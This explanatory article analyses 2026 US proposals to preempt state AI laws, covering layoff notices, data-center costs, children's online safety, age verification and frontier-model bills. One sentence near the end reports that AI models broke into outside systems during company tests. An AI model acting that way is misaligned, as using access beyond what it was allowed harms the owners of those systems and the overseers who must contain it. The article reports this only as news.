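State laws on AI job losses are mostly about collecting information from employers. They build on the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

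New York was the first state to require employers to disclose in WARN Act notices whether AI influenced the layoff, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. The state's version of the WARN Act covers employers with as few as 50 workers and layoffs of as few as 25.

Connecticut followed with SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026, three weeks before Blackburn's speech. Since October 1, employers that file a federal layoff notice with the state have had to tell Connecticut's labor department whether the layoffs result from AI or another technological change (Scace, 2026, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*).

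Neither state bars employers from replacing workers with software or makes them pay for doing so. A New Jersey bill would require 90 days' notice before an employer lays off 25 or more people because of AI, and would give those workers another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Most state proposals would only order studies.

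### What the March draft offered instead

The quarterly job reports in Blackburn's March draft would have been stricter in some ways than the state notices. They would have covered changes to people's roles as well as layoffs, CFO Dive reported, and a company that failed to file could have owed up to $1 million per violation. Individuals could also have sued to enforce the reporting requirement.

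The reports would have covered fewer employers, however, because the duty applied only to public companies, some private ones and federal agencies. Suppose a privately owned firm in Buffalo with 60 workers lays off 30 of them after buying AI software. New York requires the firm to disclose AI's role. The federal WARN Act would not apply because the firm is too small, and the March draft would probably not have covered it either. If the deal had overridden New York's rule, the firm would probably not have had to disclose AI's role in the layoffs.

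CFO Dive also wrote that the draft would preempt state laws with "conflicting AI requirements." That is weak evidence of a general preemption clause, since the article also says the draft includes a catastrophic-risk provision that Blackburn had dropped. A conflict clause would have had little effect on the layoff laws, because an employer can file a quarterly federal report and still answer a question on a state notice.

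The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan had a provision closer to the state laws. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, it would have amended the WARN Act to make employers disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, describe the AI, and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The draft would have left the state notice laws in force, because they do not regulate how anyone develops a model.

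The March draft was weaker than the state laws on electricity because Title XI relied on agreements between the energy secretary and data-center owners. The summary from Senator Blackburn's office lists no minimum terms for these agreements, and an owner that wanted no federal incentives could refuse one without penalty. Tennessee's law applies whether or not the owner agrees.

A firmer December outline from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would have made data centers pay the full cost of the energy and water infrastructure they need. If the negotiators had returned to that rule, households would have lost much less from the preemption of state laws.

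Other federal efforts in 2026 relied on companies or left the decision to the states. In March, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) called on the largest computing companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need. Ramanan and Donalds note that it has no enforcement mechanism. In July, a House committee unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to consider making data centers cover their own costs (The Current, 2026). Its sponsors assumed that states would keep setting these rules. On September 17, a Senate Democrat blocked a bipartisan bill that would make data centers pay for their demands on the grid (Weaver, 2026).

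### The administration's carve-outs

The administration's two earlier documents would have preserved some of the state laws that Blackburn's list put at risk. The December executive order exempted laws on data-center infrastructure, while the White House framework exempted only those on zoning and siting.

Of the two documents, only the order would probably have protected Tennessee's cost rule. Both would have let a county refuse to rezone farmland for a data center.

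It is harder to tell whether the framework would override statewide pauses on building data centers. Maine could have defended its pause, LD 307, by arguing that the power to decide where data centers go includes the power to bar them temporarily across the whole state. A developer would have answered that LD 307 governed whether data centers could be built, not where. New York's pause would have been harder to defend because it works through environmental permits.

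States had asked for this kind of protection. In 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures warned that the House moratorium would "circumvent" states' authority over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers, according to the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action. The carve-outs in the December order suggest that the administration had heard the complaint, but it might not have kept them in June, when its officials were already discussing preempting child-safety laws that the order had also exempted.

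Neither document exempted layoff notices.

### How exposed the laws were

The table applies both the narrower and wider readings of Blackburn's speech. Under the narrower reading, states lose only rules on the same subject as a specific federal provision, while under the wider one they lose all their rules in the area she named. The table assumes that the federal provisions resemble those in the March draft.

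| State law | Three bills | Speech, narrower reading | Speech, wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut and New York: AI disclosure in layoff notices | Stands | Probably falls | Falls |
| New Jersey's proposed benefits for workers replaced by AI | Could still pass | Could probably still pass | Barred |
| Tennessee: data centers pay for their own infrastructure | Stands | May fall | Falls |
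| Texas: rules for all very large power users | Stands | Probably stands | May fall as applied to data centers |
| Statewide construction pause | Stands | May fall | May fall |
| Local zoning | Stands | Stands | Probably stands |

The layoff-notice requirements are the most likely to be overridden, because a federal duty to report AI job losses plainly covers the same subject. Texas's law is safer than Tennessee's because it never singles out data centers, so a carve-out for generally applicable laws would probably save it. The data-center moratoriums are at some risk even on the narrower reading, since Title XI mentions the "adverse impacts" of data-center development. Mills had said that a moratorium was justified partly by the effect of data centers on electricity rates, and a developer challenging it would have quoted her.

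Even if the deal had overridden a state's electricity rate law, the old rates might not have returned. Oregon's utility commission, for example, has a general power to set reasonable rates, which it could have used to keep rates higher for data centers.

Several facts suggest that the final bill would not have gone as far as either reading. The March draft attached no preemption clause to its titles on jobs and data centers, and Blackburn did not mention electricity or layoffs in her quoted remarks. She may have been listing what the federal bill would do for communities before working out which state laws it would override. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, which had passed its cost rule a month earlier. That may have made her reluctant to override the rule, although the deal she described would probably have overridden Tennessee's social-media law too.

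The argument for a single national rule is also weaker here than for AI models. MultiState warns that varying state laws will make compliance difficult for data-center owners, but each data center stands in one state and buys its power there. Employers already file layoff notices under different state rules. The best argument for federal action is that power grids cross state borders, so a data center in Virginia can raise bills in Ohio. Federal regulators were already dealing with part of that problem. Ramanan and Donalds report that in June regulators ordered grid operators to show that their rules for connecting large users do not unfairly burden other customers. The order did not displace any state's law.

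## Who opposed the deal and what became of it

The deal seems to have stalled in July 2026, when President Trump met Blackburn and Cruz at the White House but did not endorse it. Free-speech groups had objected to the federal rules Blackburn wanted, while state officials opposed the preemption sought by the White House. In August, a Senate committee approved KOSA as a separate bill. Senators then turned to frontier models, a subject the June deal had left to the states.

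### Lawful speech and anonymous browsing

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned that the bills together "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it," according to The Next Web. FIRE argued that KOSA would give the FTC broad power to hold platforms responsible for lawful speech, and that age verification would effectively end anonymous internet use.

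Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that a rule about design could end up restricting speech. A platform that must take "reasonable care" against anxiety and depression can't know in advance what the FTC will consider reasonable, so it would probably demote or age-restrict anything that might upset a teenager, including speech the First Amendment protects. He also feared that the FTC could use such a vague standard against speech the government disliked.

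KOSA's text partly addresses this. The duty of care applies to design features such as autoplay, which a platform could switch off for minors without removing any posts. The duty also lets minors search for whatever they like. As introduced, the bill forbids the government to enforce the duty based on users' viewpoints.

The objection is stronger for recommendations. Suppose a 15-year-old watches videos about depression and the algorithm recommends more, some by people describing their recovery and some by people who encourage self-harm. A cautious company might stop recommending both kinds, because telling them apart is expensive and a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

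The critics' argument about anonymity was stronger against the app-store bill than against KOSA, which does not require age verification. Loesel pointed out that the app-store bill treats all apps alike, whether people use them to gamble, check the weather or read the Bible. Adults would have to prove their age to get any of them.

Supporters could reply that one check by an app store would expose less personal data than separate checks by dozens of apps. Loesel answered that this "simply relocates where the harms occur." But Mitchell reported that in the American Principles Project's poll, 83% of Americans supported age verification by app stores.

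The rule's popularity would not have protected it in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that decision concerned material that states may keep from minors, so it offers much less support for age checks on a weather app. Loesel thought courts were unlikely to uphold the GUARD Act's age checks for chatbots because they had rejected similar laws.

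Neither side seems to have discussed what would happen to the bargain if a court struck down the federal age checks. Courts usually leave the rest of a statute in force when they strike down one part. The preemption clause could therefore have survived, and states could have lost their own laws and received nothing in return. State age-check laws would have faced the same constitutional challenge, so the greater loss would have been related rules that a court might have upheld. The negotiators could have prevented this by writing the bill so that preemption ended if a court blocked the matching federal rule.

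Loesel complained that the NO FAKES Act would lead websites to remove content before checking whether the takedown was justified. The bill's incentives support his complaint. A site that ignores takedown notices risks heavy damages, while one that removes a legitimate parody by mistake risks little more than annoying the user, who must then file a counter-notice. Copyright law has used a similar system since 1998, and parody has survived it despite many mistaken removals.

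Loesel wanted Congress to override state AI rules, but he thought the administration would be giving up too much for "a narrow, still undefined preemption" and advised it to reject the deal.

### Joining preemption to other bills

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that had supported the 2025 moratorium, also opposed the trade. In its *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026), policy manager Ash Johnson argued that combining the subjects "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each. Johnson wanted Congress to pass preemption by itself and keep working on the other bills, which she thought would, as written, hinder innovation.

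Congress had already refused twice in 2025 to pass preemption by itself. "Preemption is a bargain," Thayer wrote in July, arguing that Congress had to offer strong federal protections if it wanted states to step back.

ITIF's objection is stronger if Blackburn described the deal accurately. Under her version, developers would still have faced three state frontier-safety laws, and employers would still have faced different rules on hiring software in Illinois, Texas and Colorado. The deal would have left much of the "regulatory fragmentation" that Johnson assumed the White House's preemption would prevent, and companies would also have had to accept several federal laws they disliked.

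The trade also carried a risk for KOSA, which passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package but failed to get through the House. In August 2026 Blackburn told colleagues that 75 senators backed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). It needed only 60, so adding preemption could only have lost it votes in the Senate. Blackburn presumably hoped that White House support would win over House Republicans, who had left the duty of care out of their own version.

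### The states' objections

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, attacked the talks on June 11. He said that overriding state laws without enacting wider federal rules would be an "amnesty for Big Tech," according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

Blackburn had used the same word in March, when she said that "instead of pushing AI amnesty," Trump had called on Congress to pass federal standards (quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*). Both Republicans therefore agreed that Congress should not override state laws without replacing them, and Blackburn could reply that her package did replace them. That reply holds for social media, where KOSA's duty of care is stricter than the law in most states, but not for chatbots under the broad White House proposal,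 which came without a federal chatbot bill.

State lawmakers made a different argument in an earlier fight, when Republicans wanted to attach preemption to a must-pass bill. A group of 280 of them told Congress that "freezing state action now would stifle needed innovation in policy design," according to The Verge Today's *State lawmakers beg Congress to let them keep regulating AI*. This argument applies even if the federal rule is good. Nobody yet knows whether banning AI companions protects teenagers better than regularly reminding them that they are talking to a machine. If New York bans companions and California requires reminders, researchers can compare the results, but a single federal rule would end the comparison.

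Blackburn answered that states would keep their power over everything outside the package. Her deal would have blocked far less state law than the moratorium. But states were learning quickly about children's use of chatbots, and neither Blackburn nor her office gave an end date for the preemption.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One of them, AB 1709, stops platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalized feeds and other features the law classifies as addictive. Another, SB 1119, requires companion-chatbot operators to provide parental controls and undergo outside child-safety audits. Newsom also signed seven bills on data centers' energy and water use, and the No Robo Bosses Act, which prohibits employers from leaving decisions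 on discipline and firing to AI alone.

If the June deal had been in force, it would probably have blocked AB 1709, because KOSA regulates the same design features. The fate of SB 1119 would have depended on whether the deal covered chatbots. The No Robo Bosses Act would probably have survived under any of the June descriptions of the deal, since it concerns how employers use finished software. With each month that passed without a deal, there were more state laws for Congress to override and more people with a reason to defend them.

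Some parents also objected. One whose child had died by suicide told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had not consulted families like hers. She wanted a strong federal bill that did not "strap the hands of the states."

### A Republican negotiation that needed Democrats

Democrats had reason to object to the process, because a Republican senator was negotiating with a Republican White House over a package that could not pass the Senate without Democratic votes. Duball (2026) wrote in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that Democrats were mostly shut out of digital policy while in the minority.

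KOSA and the NO FAKES Act both had leading Democratic sponsors, and Blackburn said in July that she was still "building bipartisan consensus." But sponsoring KOSA did not commit Democrats to accepting preemption in exchange for its passage. As introduced, KOSA let states pass stricter laws for minors, so the package Blackburn described in June would have required KOSA's Democratic sponsors to give up part of their own bill.

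House Democrats had helped negotiate the KIDS Act, which preserved stricter state laws but had weaker federal rules. Senate Democrats could also hold out for a deal with both KOSA's duty of care and the KIDS Act's protection for state laws, and wait for the midterms if Republicans refused.

Some conservatives saw that danger. One told Mitchell that the package was the White House's "last shot" at winning over populist voters angry at technology companies. Others feared that Republicans would suffer in the midterms if Democrats became the party protecting families from those companies. This worry was a reason for narrow preemption, since they believed nothing broader could pass.

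### July: a meeting without an endorsement

By June 24, a week after Blackburn's speech, the talks were in trouble. Axios reported resistance from lawmakers, advocates and administration officials, and the White House was split over how much state law to override. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the leaders of the Judiciary Committee, were trying to add two other online-safety bills to the annual defense bill, one targeting sexually explicit deepfakes and one letting victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. If they had succeeded, Congress could have claimed progress on online safety without overriding state AI laws.

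Zweifel-Keegan had already noted that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, was focused on preemption, while other House Republicans had different ideas about AI. Blackburn therefore had to satisfy at least three Republican groups before seeking Democratic support.

Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on July 20. According to Duball, who summarized reports by Punchbowl News and Politico, the president gave no final endorsement. Politico's anonymous sources said Cruz doubted the package's chances in the Senate, but Punchbowl later reported that he would support it. Cruz chaired the committee that would consider the bill, and Duball thought he would want the administration's approval before taking it up.

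Blackburn described the meeting as a discussion of "the best path forward for my legislative package" and said she wanted to finish it before the end of the year. The House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left on their calendars.

Duball gives no bill number and quotes no preemption clause, which suggests that Blackburn had not yet introduced the package. The June descriptions therefore remain the best evidence of what it would have overridden. She could have introduced a bill later, but by August the package's central part was advancing separately.

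The Senate Commerce Committee reported that it approved KOSA by voice vote on August 5 after adopting a substitute text from Blackburn. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026), the two senators called the vote "a major victory" for families. Because the committee approved KOSA as a standalone bill, Blackburn no longer needed the White House trade to advance it, at least in committee. A trade remained possible because Senate leaders could still have combined KOSA with preemption on the floor or in negotiations with the House.

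### The turn to frontier models

The House had its own preemption bill by then. Roll Call had reported that the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would override state laws for three years. That draft was the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as H.R. 9925. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

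Cruz also planned a committee vote on a bipartisan framework for frontier models, separate from the vote on children's bills, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*. He canceled the frontier vote that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

In September, Reuters reported that Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized the terms:

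- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The bill would override state AI laws.

The negotiators had not published the bill's text, and Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, so it is unclear which state laws the bill would have overridden. The most likely were the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because they cover the same risks as the bill.

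That would have reversed the June deal's treatment of the states, since no one reported that the September bill covered children's safety. If Congress had passed both bills, states would have lost control of two of the subjects they had been most active on. This would have been closer to what the White House asked for in March than either bill alone.

The September talks offered more in exchange, though, because none of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power to block a model's release. By Thayer's standard, that makes a much better case for preemption, but the case would have depended on who tested the models, which the negotiators had not settled. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. If Congress had let companies test their own models, the government would have had to rely on a company's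 own evidence when deciding whether to block its model.

Pressure to act grew that month as AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord instead. The companies promised internal controls and independent auditors, but an accord between the president and private companies cannot override state law. Meanwhile, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

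### The midterms and the floor proposals

Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of KOSA, the KIDS Act and the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce them. Duball reported in July that House Democrats had discussed forming a bipartisan AI group if they won the majority.

The election made a broad federal ceiling on state AI rules harder to pass, but it did not rule out preemption. Trump can still veto a bill that lets states add stricter rules, and Democrats such as Trahan and Klobuchar had been willing to discuss overriding some state laws in exchange for strong federal ones.

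Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee. Duball wrote that she would not return to Congress after the midterms, but her Senate term runs until January 2031, so she would leave only if she won. He also noted the irony that, as governor, she might support the kind of state laws she was trying to override as a senator.

On November 19, three House members proposed federal rules for frontier models that would not stop states from going further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the planned SAFE AI Act. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could impose civil penalties and use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

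Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." A revised FRONTIER Act put forward the same day would also keep stricter state laws, which the June draft would have suspended.

A floor would protect Illinois's annual audits and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline even if the federal rules were looser. Developers would get less of what they wanted from preemption, because they would still have to check each state's law. The outline is not yet a bill, and its effect could depend on the exact wording. For example, a clause that preserves "stronger" state laws would leave courts to decide whether a 72-hour deadline for a short report is stronger than a 15-day deadline for a detailed one. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who released the outline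 with Jacobs and Maloy, said they were still seeking advice on the text.
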